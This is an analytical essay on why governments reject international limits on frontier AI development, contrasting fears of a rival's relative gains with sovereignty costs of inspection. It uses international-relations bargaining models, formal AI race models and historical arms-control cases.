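# Relative-gains fears and sovereignty costs as obstacles to limits on frontier AI development

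## Two reasons a state may refuse to limit its own AI

A government can turn down an international limit on its own most advanced artificial intelligence for two quite different reasons. It may fear that a rival will come out of the agreement stronger, or it may object to outsiders deciding, or inspecting, what happens on its own soil. Within ten days in September 2026 the president of the United States gave both. On 13 September Donald Trump said he wanted to keep the American lead over China "because whoever wins AI wins", according to ABC13's *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026), and on 22 September he told the UN General Assembly that his country "totally rejects" what he called a globalist scheme to control the technology, as Borenstein (2026) reported in *Is it 'killer robots' or 'super intelligence'?*

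Anyone drafting an agreement needs to know which reason is behind a state's refusal. Less intrusive inspections may win over a government that dislikes inspectors, but they offer nothing to one that expects to fall behind even if every party complies. Terms that even out the gains address the fear of falling behind but not the objection to inspectors, and they may need more foreign supervision to administer.

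### What a limit would restrict

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. A general-purpose system can write software, answer questions and carry out research tasks with a single model, whereas an older program might only play chess. Because the most capable systems keep changing, any fixed definition of frontier AI soon becomes outdated. A limit is an agreed restriction on a state's own development of such systems, which in practice mostly means development by companies on its territory.

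Many proposals for limiting AI start with computing power. *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a brief from the UN's scientific advisers, treats it as one of the most promising things to check, since nobody can build frontier systems without it. The usual measure is the number of arithmetic operations in a training run, the process in which a model learns from data. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a treaty with two thresholds based on this measure. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that wants to halt the development of AI far beyond human ability. The treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴, and leave smaller runs alone. This ceiling is low. By the paper's figures,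 the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, already on the market when the paper was written, took about four times as many operations to train. The treaty would also require anyone holding more than 16 top-end AI chips (16 cost around $500,000 in 2025) to keep them in a monitored facility.

A cap need not be permanent. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, imagines one that the parties raise in steps as they become satisfied that it is safe. He also points out that a cap on computing power does not stop progress, because developers keep finding better training data and algorithms.

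Some proposals therefore add bans on certain research. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, argues that a durable halt has to cover algorithms and data as well as chips, and that research bans are much harder to check than chip counts. He cites an analysis of the algorithmic advances behind the models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, which found that researchers had developed around half of them with less computing power than eight top-end chips supply. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size in the world. Inspectors would instead have to interview researchers, read code or sit in laboratories. The choice of what to limit therefore affects which objection a government is likely to raise.

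Pacing is a milder limit that means deliberately slowing frontier progress without stopping it. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown in case one became necessary, as Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, one of those companies, then set out a plan for pacing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). His plan lets training continue while developers take enough time to make each model safe and outside evaluators confirm that they have done so. Most of the plan concerns companies and democratic governments. Only its last step, coordination with authoritarian governments, would require rival states to agree on a limit.

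### Rules for others and limits on oneself

Governments find it much easier to agree on restraining others than themselves. In May 2026, American and Chinese delegations discussed AI at a summit in Beijing, and their governments planned to set up a protocol to keep powerful models from criminals, terrorists and other non-state actors. Yet in an interview broadcast during the summit, US treasury secretary Scott Bessent said it was "of utmost importance" for the United States to keep its lead, as Lawder reported for Reuters.

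The two positions are consistent. Neither government has to give up anything it wants to build under a rule against terrorists. Each can enforce the rule with its own police and courts, both are safer for it, and neither has much reason to worry if the other is unusually good at catching terrorists. By contrast, a state that limits its own programme gives up systems it would have valued, perhaps for its army as well as its economy. It also has to obey a rule that it would normally be responsible for enforcing.

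In his classic 1978 article *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, Jervis observes that without an international sovereign, even states satisfied with the status quo have trouble reaching goals they share. Finke applies this to AI. Unless the parties gain some technical means of switching off each other's chips, he expects that little besides the damage to its reputation would deter a great power that signed a limit from leaving or cheating.

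MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, draw a similar line for practical reasons. They want the two governments to exchange methods for testing models and reducing common dangers, and they advise against treating the talks as arms control. In such an exchange, each side adopts a safeguard because it thinks the safeguard is sensible, whereas in an arms-control deal each side holds back only because the other does, so it must care about what the other is actually doing and what the other gains.

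A rule aimed at criminals can also limit a state's own AI industry. To keep a powerful model away from criminals, a government might have to stop its own companies from publishing the model for anyone to download, and China's developers publish almost all of theirs. MacCarthy and Schonander warn that Beijing would see American pressure on this point as a backdoor attempt to hold back China's industry. Still, most cooperation against non-state actors is weak evidence about whether the same governments would restrain themselves.

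A state that restricts its own companies through domestic law can repeal that law at any time and need not admit foreign officials. But its rivals can keep developing AI. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months.

### Unequal gains, cheating and intrusion

Suppose two bakeries on the same street both open on Sundays. Neither makes money that day, but each opens because customers who found it shut might switch to the other for good. If both closed, the smaller bakery would save £200 a week and the larger one, which has more staff, would save £500. The owner of the smaller bakery still refuses to agree that both should close.

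A baker might refuse an agreement with a larger neighbouring bakery for any of three reasons, and her neighbour would hear the same answer each time. She might fear that the larger bakery will use its extra £300 a week to lower prices and, in a few years, drive her out of business. She might suspect that it will close its shop but keep selling to hotels from the back. Or the agreement might let an accountant inspect both bakeries' order books every month, and she would rather not show hers to anyone.

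International relations scholars call the £200 and the £500 absolute gains, meaning what each party gets compared with having no agreement. Relative gains compare the parties with each other, and here the larger bakery gains £300 more. A relative-gains fear is the worry that a rival will gain more from an agreement than one's own state, even if both comply and both benefit. A fear of cheating is the worry that the rival will secretly break the agreement while one's own state keeps it. A sovereignty cost is the authority, secrecy or freedom of decision that a state loses by accepting outside rules, bodies or inspectors. The owner who minds about her order book faces a similar cost, although a shop has no legal sovereignty.

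Scholars have long argued about how much a state's fear that others will gain more adds to its fear that they will cheat. In the 1988 article *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation*, the political scientist Joseph Grieco objected that the more hopeful theorists of international institutions had concentrated on cheating. He argued that states also watch the gap between their own gains and those of other states, and that institutions that catch cheats do not remove this obstacle.

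The gap might matter more with AI than in most trades. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), a paper on how the United States could reassure other countries about its AI, raises the possibility that a small early lead would compound into a much larger one. Foreign governments might then see American possession of very powerful AI as a threat to their sovereignty, serious enough for some to risk nuclear war. Although this threat concerns sovereignty, it belongs with relative gains because those governments would fear domination by a stronger rival. A sovereignty cost, as defined above, comes from the agreement itself, and a state could incur it even if its rival gained nothing.

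Finke gives an example of such a cost. If the parties appoint a council of experts to decide when the cap on training may rise, the council may be more cautious than a member government, or may worry about different dangers. The government would then have to wait for permission to do something it considers safe. Finke expects this prospect to make states less willing to join. The checks Scher lists for research bans would be more intrusive, and include full-time auditors inside AI companies, monitoring software on researchers' computers and search warrants approved by an international judge. A government could object to all of these checks even if it trusted its rival completely and did not worry about who gains more.

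Fears of cheating and of unequal gains are harder to tell apart, because a state that cheats successfully also gains on its rivals. If an objection would disappear were the rival certain to keep every promise, it is about cheating. Public statements often don't make clear which fear is behind them. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rejects a pause in AI development partly on the ground that authoritarian states must not build AI first. Those states could build it first by breaking a pause, by never joining it, or by making better use of a pause that everyone observed. Only the last of these involves relative gains alone.

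A government may also refuse a limit simply because it does not believe in the danger and so sees no absolute gain in the limit. Roytburg (2026), in *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'*, reports that Trump had called the existential threat from AI a "hoax" earlier in September. How strongly a government believes in the danger also affects its other objections. Finke attributes states' acceptance of international nuclear inspections, which they might otherwise have found too costly or intrusive, to a strong conviction that nuclear war was an unacceptable risk.

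### Why checking compliance is not enough

Verification is any process that gives one party evidence that another is keeping its commitments. Scher and Thiergart (2024) describe it similarly in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* and add that it typically works by detecting violations. Verification is mutual when each side submits to it on the same terms. It is the natural answer to a fear of cheating. The bakery owner, for example, could put a camera on her neighbour's back door.

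Verification does little to reduce sovereignty costs and may well increase them. Less intrusive methods help keep these costs down. A method's intrusiveness is the amount of access it needs to sites, data or people, together with the amount of unrelated information it exposes. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), a paper on why racing to build superintelligence defeats itself, describes the ideal as a process that reveals only whether a state is complying. Real methods fall short of this, especially when the forbidden activity looks like a permitted one or sits close to military secrets. AI has both problems, because the same chips and many of the same skills serve civilian and military ends. Scher and Thiergart found that many of the more sophisticated technical methods were not ready, and that physical access to data centres could often replace them. That is more encouraging to a government worried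 about cheating than to one worried about letting inspectors in. Openness sufficient to prove compliance may also expose a state to harm, a problem specialists call the transparency–security trade-off.

When states would gain unequally from an agreement, its terms need to change. One option is parity, which sets the same permitted level for every party. Another is benefit sharing, in which a state that gains more from advanced AI passes on some of the money, technology, access or influence. The larger bakery could pay the smaller one £150 a week, and both would then be £350 better off. Scher and Thiergart leave benefit sharing out of their study of verification, which is reasonable because dividing gains is a different problem from catching violations.

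Verification does not remove relative-gains fears. Suppose the bakery camera works perfectly and shows a locked door and a dark kitchen every Sunday for five years. The smaller bakery's owner now has excellent evidence that the agreement is being honoured, but the larger bakery is still gaining £300 a week on hers. If she was worried about that before, she is just as worried now. *The Manhattan Trap* notes that, in game theory terms, verification "doesn't change the payoffs of the game". The remark is about the difference between checking a rival and binding it, but it applies here too, because the gap between the two sides' payoffs stays the same when the payoffs do.

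An AI treaty could work out in the same way even if every country complied fully. Finke, writing in July 2026, put American models about seven months ahead of Chinese ones. A common ceiling of 10²⁴ operations, well below what leading developers use, would take away much of the value of that lead, and Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their agreement cedes it. If the treaty instead froze each country at its present level, the United States would keep its lead and China would sign away its chance of catching up. A cap on computing power alone would leave developers free to improve their algorithms, so the country with the better algorithm researchers could pull ahead without breaking the rules.

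Equal limits are therefore an awkward remedy, since a state that is behind may regard them as fair while the state in front sees them as the loss it feared. Verification might help a little if a government overestimates its rival's capabilities and inspections correct the mistake, but inspections could also reveal that the rival is further ahead than anyone thought. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023), which is mostly about how to check compliance, acknowledges at the outset that verification is "far from the only issue" that could defeat common rules on AI.

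Governments have little incentive to say which objection matters most to them. Complaining about foreign inspectors may sound more respectable than admitting to a wish to stay ahead, and a government that wants to stay ahead can always ask for inspections it knows the other side will refuse. The evidence therefore has to come from several sources. Some past negotiations stalled over inspection, and others over how many ships or missiles each side could keep. Researchers have also studied treaties statistically and used experiments and polls to test what turns people against an agreement. On AI itself, the evidence includes government statements and decisions since 2023, engineers' work on how much cheating they could detect and how much a state would have to reveal, and draft agreements from several groups. The aim is to learn from this evidence whether a state that turned down a limit would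 have accepted it if the gains had been more equal, or if the inspectors had seen less.

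## Theory of relative gains: when a rival's larger benefit blocks a deal

How much more can a rival gain from an agreement before a state prefers no agreement at all? In *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation*, Grieco offered a formula for the answer. He wrote as a realist, one of the scholars who stress that no world government protects states from each other. A state in this position, he argued, need not want to dominate anyone, but it does want to stop others from growing stronger relative to itself. It will therefore turn down an arrangement that offers it large gains if it expects its partner to gain more. His formula is:

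U = V − k(W − V)

Here V is the state's own gain, W is its partner's gain, and k measures how sensitive the state is to the gap between them. U is the agreement's value to the state after accounting for that gap, and the state accepts if U is above zero.

Suppose an agreement would bring one state a gain of V = 10 and its rival a gain of W = 14. If k is 0.5, the gap of 4 lowers U by 2, to 8, and the state accepts. If k is 3, the gap lowers U by 12, to −2, and the state refuses. The state is indifferent when k equals V/(W − V), which is 2.5 here. The smaller bakery, which gains £200 to its neighbour's £500, is indifferent when k is only two-thirds. The £150 payment would close the gap, and the bakery would then accept at any value of k.

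Grieco thought that k was always above zero, even between allies. He expected it to be larger between long-time adversaries, in matters of security, and where a state can easily turn its gains into power. All three conditions apply to the United States and China on AI. But nobody can observe k directly, and it is circular to infer a high k from a state's refusal of a deal and then use it to explain that refusal.

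Lieshout (1992), in *Neo-institutional realism*, showed that the formula can contradict Grieco's own verbal rule. Under the rule, a state that gains 25 while its partner gains 60 should refuse. With k at 0.7, however, the formula gives 25 − 0.7 × (60 − 25) = 0.5, so the state accepts. Lieshout also criticized Grieco for neglecting what happens to a state without an agreement. A state may hate that an ally will profit far more from their alliance, and still join because the alternative is destruction by a common enemy.

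This second complaint matters a great deal for AI. Suppose the limit in the example also averted a catastrophe in which each state would have lost 100. Their gains become 110 and 114, the gap is still 4, and even the state with k at 3 now values the agreement at 98. It would refuse only if it were more than nine times as sensitive to the gap. But if its government does not believe in the catastrophe, it will leave out the 100 and still value the agreement at −2.

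### How many rivals count

Duncan Snidal replied to Grieco in *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation* (1991), arguing that concern about relative gains is a serious obstacle to cooperation when only two states are involved, but weakens as the number of states grows.

A simplified version of his reasoning starts with a state that cares only about its position relative to others. In a world of two states, it compares its gain of 10 with its rival's 14, finds itself 4 behind and refuses. Any other unequal split would also put one of the two behind, and an equal split would leave their relative positions unchanged, so two such states have no reason to cooperate. If there is a third state of the same size that takes no part and gains nothing, the average gain of the other two states is 7, and the first state comes out 3 ahead of that average by cooperating. With eleven states,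 nine of them outside the deal, the other ten gain 1.4 on average and it comes out 8.6 ahead. As the number of states grows, what it gains on the outsiders far outweighs what it loses to its partner. Refusing also becomes riskier, because other pairs may cooperate and leave it behind.

Critics questioned how general the result was. In *The Relative-Gains Problem for International Cooperation* (Grieco, Powell and Snidal, 1993), Grieco objected that Snidal's assumptions let him avoid the realist argument. Snidal replied with another proof, which he said did not depend on those assumptions. Ten years later, Mosher (2003) argued in *Relative Gains Concerns when the Number of States in the International System Increases* that analyses of this kind rested on two implicit and inaccurate assumptions.

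Frontier AI looks much more like the two-state case than the eleven-state case. There are nearly 200 countries, but if Washington thinks only Beijing could use advanced AI to overpower it, it will care little about how much the others gain. An average that weights all countries equally is useless for measuring the relative gains that concern Washington.

A limit also differs from the cooperation in the example, where two partners pull ahead of everyone else. CORDIS's *The absolute-relative-gains debate and the possibility of cooperation in varying situations*, a project summary in the European Commission's research database, describes Snidal's analysis as one of two states cooperating while others remain outside. When two leading states hold back their own AI, the outsiders gain on them and also benefit from any reduction in the danger without giving anything up. More outside countries would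 therefore make the leaders more reluctant to accept a limit, unless it covered those countries too. Most outsiders are currently too far behind for this to be urgent, but it is a reason to expect both leaders to want the limit to bind third countries.

### When a lead can become coercion

Grieco treated a state's dislike of a rival's larger gain as part of the state's preferences. Powell (1991), in *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory*, derived it from the state's circumstances instead. The states in his model want only to gain as much as possible for themselves. They worry about a rival's larger gain only when the rival could use it against them by force without unacceptable losses.

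In a made-up example, two states each hold assets worth 50, and the winner of a war would take all 100. They are equally strong, so each has a 50% chance of winning. Fighting costs each side 5, which makes an attack worth 45 on average, so neither attacks. They then sign the agreement that brings one of them 10 and the other 14. The state that gained more spends the difference on weapons, which raises its chance of winning to 60%. An attack is now worth 55 to it, more than the 50 it already holds. Its partner can expect 35 from a war plus the 10 from the agreement, which is less than the 50 it would have kept by not signing.

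If each side lost 20 by fighting, the attack would be worth only 40. The stronger state would not attack, and its partner would keep its 50 and its gain of 10. The gap between the two gains is 4 in both cases, but it blocks the agreement only when the losses from fighting are small.

Grieco found Powell's model constructive but thought it left out other reasons why states are sensitive to gaps in gains. One is extortion, since a stronger state can often get what it wants by making threats, without a war. Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, takes this broader view. He argues that relative gains block a mutually beneficial agreement only if the states cannot credibly promise not to exploit their gains later and cannot divide the gains in a way that preserves the present balance. Tit-for-tat, the usual remedy for broken promises, may fail here because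 the weaker state may no longer be strong enough to retaliate by the time it wants to.

Whether an AI lead is dangerous in this sense depends on what the leader could do with it. The leader might find software flaws faster than a rival could repair them, and use them to disable the rival's forces. It might also learn to track submarines and mobile missile launchers, or to intercept missiles, until the rival could no longer count on its ability to retaliate. *Demonstrating Restraint* raises the possibility that a small lead would compound, which makes these outcomes more plausible. If AI systems do much of the work of improving AI, the state with the better systems improves them faster, and a rival that looks only slightly behind may have little time to respond.

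There are strong reasons to doubt that a lead in AI would give a state a decisive military advantage. A nuclear-armed state that expects to lose its deterrent can disperse its forces, build more of them or threaten to use them early, and an attacker has to be nearly certain of destroying them all. Armies also take years to buy equipment and learn to use it, while the American lead is about seven months. A rival can shorten that lead further by copying published methods, hiring researchers and stealing secrets.

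These doubts are most convincing when the lead stays about the same size. A country can't rebuild its army in seven months, so its rival will have equivalent systems before the work is finished. The doubts are less convincing if the lead grows while the leader is using it, since the rival may then never catch up. The fear of relative gains is therefore most reasonable for systems that can greatly speed up AI research or undermine nuclear retaliation, and much less so for systems that mainly make a rival's economy somewhat richer.

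This favours some limits. A ceiling low enough to keep both sides from building the most dangerous systems would also reduce what either could do with an advantage below it. The leading state would still give up its chance of a decisive lead, but as long as the ceiling held, it would no longer have to fear that the state behind might get one.

### Bargaining over the terms and enforcing them

A state that does not fear its rival may also hold out against unequal terms because it wants a better deal. In that case, the labels *absolute gains* and *relative gains* are misleading. *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* (2024) makes this argument about a dispute between China and India, noting that when two parties divide a good, one gets more only if the other gets less.

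Fearon separates this bargaining problem from the fear of being exploited later. Usually, many possible agreements would leave every party better off, but the parties disagree about which is best and must choose one before they can enforce it. In Fearon's view, most subjects involve first a problem of choosing terms and then a problem of preventing cheating. Earlier theorists had tended to classify each subject, such as arms or trade, as one or the other.

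His model has two states and two possible agreements, each of which favours one state. In the bargaining phase both hold out, and the first to give way gets the agreement that favours the other. Neither enjoys the benefits of cooperation in the meantime. Once they agree, each can gain by cheating until the other notices, at which point cooperation ends for good.

An agreement is easier to enforce when the states expect to deal with each other for longer, because a state that cheats has more to lose. Unequal agreements are harder to enforce than equal ones. Suppose cooperation is worth 1 a year in total, a state that cheats gets 2 a year until it is caught, and each state loses 0.1 a year without cooperation. If future benefits are discounted at 10% a year, a state that receives half the benefits will keep its word if the other would detect cheating within about 3.4 years. For a state that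 receives only 40%, the limit falls to about 2.7 years. Unequal gains therefore require better verification, even when no state fears coercion.

The same long future that helps enforcement makes bargaining harder. In Fearon's model, if neither state gives way at once, the expected delay before agreement is:

T = (x − y) / (r[1 + c₁ + c₂ − (x − y)])

Here x and y are one state's shares under the agreement it prefers and the one it does not, r is the yearly discount rate, and c₁ and c₂ are the two states' yearly losses while they have no agreement. If the choice is between a 60–40 split and a 40–60 split, and each state loses 0.1 a year while they argue, the expected delay is two years at a discount rate of 10% and ten years at 2%. States that care more about the future value the better terms more and lose less by postponing the benefits.

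A permanent limit on AI would raise the stakes in this way, because it would fix states' relative positions for decades. A temporary cap or one the parties agreed to revisit would give each state less reason to hold out, though it might also give each less reason to comply. Fearon notes that in negotiations among many states, a state has less reason to hold out because the rest may go ahead without it, but this hardly applies to a state essential to any agreement. Neither the United States nor China has much reason to fear that the world will agree on an effective limit without it.

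A shared danger helps states reach a deal sooner because it makes delay more harmful. If each state in the example believed it was losing 0.6 a year instead of 0.1, the expected delay at a 2% discount rate would fall from ten years to five.

Fearon also argues that states have no reason to negotiate seriously over an agreement they do not expect to be enforceable. The negotiations that take place are therefore mostly ones in which the parties thought they could handle cheating, so disputes about terms are overrepresented in the historical record. The frequency of these disputes does not prove that cheating is a minor obstacle.

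### Formal models of AI races

In the theories above, the worst outcome for a state is losing to its rival, but in an AI race everyone can lose. In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a level of skill, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest skill minus safety wins. The winner's AI is safe with a probability equal to the winner's safety level. Otherwise there is a disaster, and every team's payoff is 0.

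A safe victory is worth 1 to the winning team and 1 − e to the others, where e is the level of "enmity" between teams and plays much the same role as Grieco's k. When e is 0, a team does not mind who wins safely, and when e is 1, it minds a rival's safe victory as much as a disaster.

If the teams know nothing about anyone's skill, including their own, each of n teams chooses a safety level of μ/(ne), up to the maximum of 1. With two teams, μ at 1 and full enmity (e = 1), the safety level is 0.5 and the chance of disaster is 50%. Adding a third team raises that chance to 67%. If the two teams halve their enmity instead, they choose full safety and the chance of disaster falls to zero. The teams dislike disaster equally in all these cases. They take the risk because only the winner gets the prize, but a disaster would harm every team.

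Teams can face a higher chance of disaster when they know each other's skill. When all skill levels are public, the leading team chooses a safety level of Δ/e, where Δ is its lead over the runner-up and e is the enmity between teams. If it were any more cautious, the runner-up would be tempted to overtake it by taking less care. With full enmity (e = 1), a leader that is 0.6 ahead accepts a 40% chance of disaster, while one that is 0.2 ahead accepts 80%. Averaged over all possible skill levels of two teams, the chance of disaster is 67%, compared with 50% when they know nothing about skill levels.

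A government in the lead could cite this result to argue against parity. If an agreement on equal levels collapsed, the race would resume between closely matched rivals, and inspections might have shown each rival how close the other was. However, the model doesn't include an agreement, so it can't be used to estimate how likely a collapse would be. It also assumes that one team takes the whole prize and that more safety always means slower development.

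In *The IAEA Solution* (2022), Eoghan Stafford and the political scientist Robert Trager model a leader and a laggard developing a technology whose benefits go mainly to its owner but whose accidents harm both. They find that the leader can sometimes reduce the danger by sharing knowledge with the laggard in return for its giving up the race. The title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps countries with civilian nuclear technology while checking that they do not divert it to weapons. Sharing narrows the gap in what the two sides gain, as the payment between the bakeries did. It also gives a rival something useful, so it works only under some conditions.

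*Welfare Implications of Safety-Performance Tradeoffs in AI Safety Research* (2022), by Trager, Paolo Bova and colleagues, examines what happens when researchers make AI easier to build safely. Competing developers may use the improvement to push performance further, which cancels some or all of the reduction in risk. Better safety techniques therefore may not be able to replace an agreement to slow down.

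*The Manhattan Trap* argues that the United States and China face a trust dilemma over superintelligence, in which each prefers to hold back if the other does. In a prisoner's dilemma, each would prefer to race whatever the other did.

Some invented numbers show how the size of the danger decides between these two games. Suppose that mutual restraint is worth 60 to each state. A state that races alone gets 100 and leaves its rival with 20, unless there is a catastrophe, which is worth 0 to both and has a 50% chance of happening. If both race, each is equally likely to win, but in their hurry they raise the chance of catastrophe to 70%. The average value to one state of each choice is then:

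| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **State holds back** | 60 | 10 |
| **State races** | 50 | 18 |

The state does better to hold back if its rival holds back and to race if its rival races, which makes this a trust dilemma. If the chance of catastrophe from racing alone were below 40%, the state would prefer to race even if its rival held back.

If the state's sensitivity to gaps in Grieco's formula is 1, winning safely is worth 180 to it, because it adds its lead of 80 to its gain of 100. At a 50% risk of catastrophe, racing alone is worth 90, which beats the 60 from mutual restraint. The risk would have to exceed two-thirds before the state preferred to hold back. The state in the table would not race if it had proof that its rival was holding back. A state that also values its lead would learn from the same proof that it could race alone and probably win, so an agreement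 would need to punish violations or offer it more for staying in.

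## Theory of sovereignty costs: authority, secrecy and exposure

Even an agreement that divides its gains evenly can reduce each state's control over its own affairs. In 2000, Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal described these sovereignty costs as running from mild to severe. The mildest is an unwanted outcome on a single issue, as when a government has to forbid a training run that it would have allowed. A state loses more when it gives up authority over a whole issue, for instance to Finke's council of experts, because the council may make decisions that the government did not foresee when it signed. The costs are highest when an agreement interferes in a state's relations with its own citizens or territory, as it would if an international judge could approve the search of a laboratory in California or Hangzhou.

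Sovereignty costs depend partly on how an agreement is designed. Binding force makes a commitment harder to abandon. A government that has only announced that it will stay below 10²⁴ operations can drop the policy when a better model comes within reach, but under a treaty it would be breaking international law. Precision leaves less room for interpretation, since a numerical limit rules out every training run above it, whereas a government could describe almost any run as "responsible". Delegation gives an outside body the power to interpret the rules, settle disputes or write new rules, and its costs are the hardest to predict.

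A precise rule can lower the sovereignty costs of delegation, because it leaves the outside body less to decide. Such a rule is difficult to set for AI, because somebody has to keep revising the ceiling as algorithms improve. The parties could keep the power to revise it for themselves and require unanimity, but then any one of them could block a change.

Guzman (2003) lists formal treaty status, compulsory dispute settlement and monitoring as ways for states to make their promises more credible, because each makes a violation more damaging to the state that commits it. A government that weakens these provisions to protect its sovereignty gives its rivals more reason to fear that it will cheat.

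### Three objections called sovereignty

Officials who invoke sovereignty may be objecting in principle. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's general definition of sovereignty is supreme authority within a territory, and a foreign body with power over a domestic laboratory infringes that authority even if it is honest, competent and discreet. Or officials may want to protect secrets, such as the location of a military data centre or the methods behind a company's best model. They may instead be protecting somebody at home, such as a company that dislikes regulation or a ministry that an inspection would embarrass.

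If a rival could gain nothing from the access, the objection in principle to outsiders holding authority would be as strong as before, but the wish to keep secrets from that rival would disappear. Only some domestic objections would remain. A company worried about foreign competitors copying its methods would lose its reason to object, but a company that dislikes the expense of compliance would still complain, and so would a general who has been hiding waste from his own government.

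### How openness can make an agreement impossible

In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, the political scientists Coe and Vaynman (2019) work out when the protection of secrets rules out an agreement. They begin by asking why rivals accept an expensive arms race when each could prove that it is not arming by letting the other inspect it.

The model has two states, here called the inspector and the host. In each period, the inspector either offers the host a share of what they are disputing or takes costly action against it, such as a war or an arms build-up. The host decides whether to admit monitoring and whether to accept the offer. It can then try to arm in secret, which costs money and may fail. The inspector always learns of a successful attempt but may miss a failed one.

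Under an agreement, the host stays unarmed and the inspector makes it better offers in return. These stop if the inspector catches the host cheating. The host will keep its word only if:

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − c

In this condition, c is the cost of an attempt to arm, λ is its chance of success, and τ is the chance that the inspector notices a failed attempt. S is the two states' combined savings from an agreement. G is how much better off the host would be if newly armed than if caught and punished, and δ discounts the next period slightly. The left side is what the host risks losing, and the right side is the temptation to cheat.

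In a made-up example, the disputed issues are worth 100 in total. A conflict now would leave the inspector with 70 and the host with 20, and destroy the other 10. Once armed, the host could expect 85. An attempt to arm lowers the host's payoff by 1 and has a 10% chance of success, so the temptation is 0.1 × (85 − 20) − 1, or 5.5. The agreement can offer the host at most 10 on top of its 20, which is the amount a conflict would destroy. The host forfeits this reward if its attempt succeeds or if the inspector notices a failed one. The inspector has to notice about half of all failed attempts for the host's expected loss to match the temptation of 5.5.

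Coe and Vaynman call this the transparency requirement. If satellites and spies are enough to meet it, as they may be, the states can make a deal without inspections. But if the inspector notices only 20% of failed attempts this way, for example, the host has to allow inspections, and the inspector may learn things that would help it in a conflict.

That creates a second condition, the security requirement. The host can always expel the inspectors and start arming, which is worth about 25.5 to it in the example. It needs at least that much from the agreement, so the agreement can give the inspector at most 74.5. If inspections raise what the inspector expects from a conflict above 74.5, the inspector would do better to attack than to keep the agreement. The table assumes that the host loses whatever the inspector gains in a conflict.

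| Inspector's extra gain in a conflict for each 10 points of added detection | Least detection that deters cheating | Most detection that is safe for the host | Deal possible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 100% | Yes |
| 1 | 54% | 65% | Yes |
| 2 | 59% | 43% | No |

In the last row, any inspection thorough enough for one state is too dangerous for the other, so they reach no agreement even though both would be better off with one. This is the severe form of the transparency–security trade-off. In an online appendix, Coe and Vaynman let both states arm and inspect each other, and find that a severe trade-off for either state is enough to prevent a deal.

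When inspections reveal nothing of military use, however, a deal is always possible in the model, no matter how tempting it is to cheat or how slowly the inspector would respond. If this is right, fear of cheating seldom fully explains a failed negotiation, because one must also explain why the states did not agree to enough inspection.

The inspector can also accept a lower detection rate when a conflict would be more destructive. If a conflict destroyed 20 instead of 10, and the inspector bore all of the loss, it would need to notice only about 19% of failed attempts, which its satellites and spies could already do. Governments that expect an AI race to end in catastrophe should therefore accept less thorough inspection, as well as less equal gains.

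The model cannot show that unequal gains are unimportant, because it assumes that states can divide the savings from peace however they like. Coe and Vaynman say their results depend on whether there are savings to divide, not on who gets them. The dispute over terms that Fearon describes never arises in the model. The model also leaves out any objection to foreign authority itself, so the host state objects to inspectors only because of what they might reveal.

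### Iraq, the interwar powers and the superpowers

Coe and Vaynman test the model on three settings, starting with Iraq between 1990 and 2003. Iraq had suspended its nuclear, biological and chemical weapons programmes by 1996, yet it kept obstructing the inspectors who could have confirmed this. Spying could not replace inspections, because American intelligence agencies had missed much of the nuclear programme before the 1991 Gulf War, and most of the biological programme came to light only when Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected after a family quarrel.

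Inspections threatened Saddam personally. The United States was trying to help his opponents overthrow him, and the CIA had penetrated the inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with plotters. The most sensitive sites were his palaces and the offices of the Special Security Organization, an agency that concealed weapons work and also guarded his life. Almost all the obstructed visits were to such sites. On captured tapes, Saddam and his officials discuss whether giving in to the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime. American officials mostly took the obstruction as a sign that he had weapons to hide.

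The tapes and the pattern of obstruction are good evidence that exposure mattered to Iraq. Coe and Vaynman go further and argue that without the trade-off there would have been no war. They note that American investigators established the truth about Iraq's weapons after the invasion. But those investigators worked in an occupied country, and it is much less certain that inspectors could have satisfied Washington while Saddam was still in power.

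Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships but not armies or air forces. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, and the British Admiralty was confident that it would hear of any new one. The naval treaties of 1922 and 1930 therefore needed no inspections. Aircraft factories could switch from civilian to military production, and former conscripts could be recalled for war, so limits on these forces would have required foreigners to look inside factories and barracks.

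Britain refused to accept inspections. The Admiralty warned in 1932 that some of its stocks of war material had fallen dangerously low, which was acceptable only as long as other countries did not know. Britain also wanted to hide its weakness from France. It had guaranteed France's security against Germany in the Treaty of Locarno, and ministers feared that an inspection would show the French how little the guarantee was worth. The United States worried that inspections would let Japan learn about the defences of the Philippines. But France would not accept limits on air or land forces without inspections.

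The United States and the Soviet Union failed to agree on a nuclear missile freeze in 1964 but limited missiles in the SALT I agreement of 1972. Coe and Vaynman attribute the difference to reconnaissance satellites, which could count missile silos without inspectors visiting them. But a footnote in the appendix mentions that a freeze in 1964 would also have left the Soviet Union with fewer weapons than the United States. Moscow would be expected to refuse in 1964 whether it objected to inspection or to an inferior position, so comparing these two cases can't show which objection mattered.

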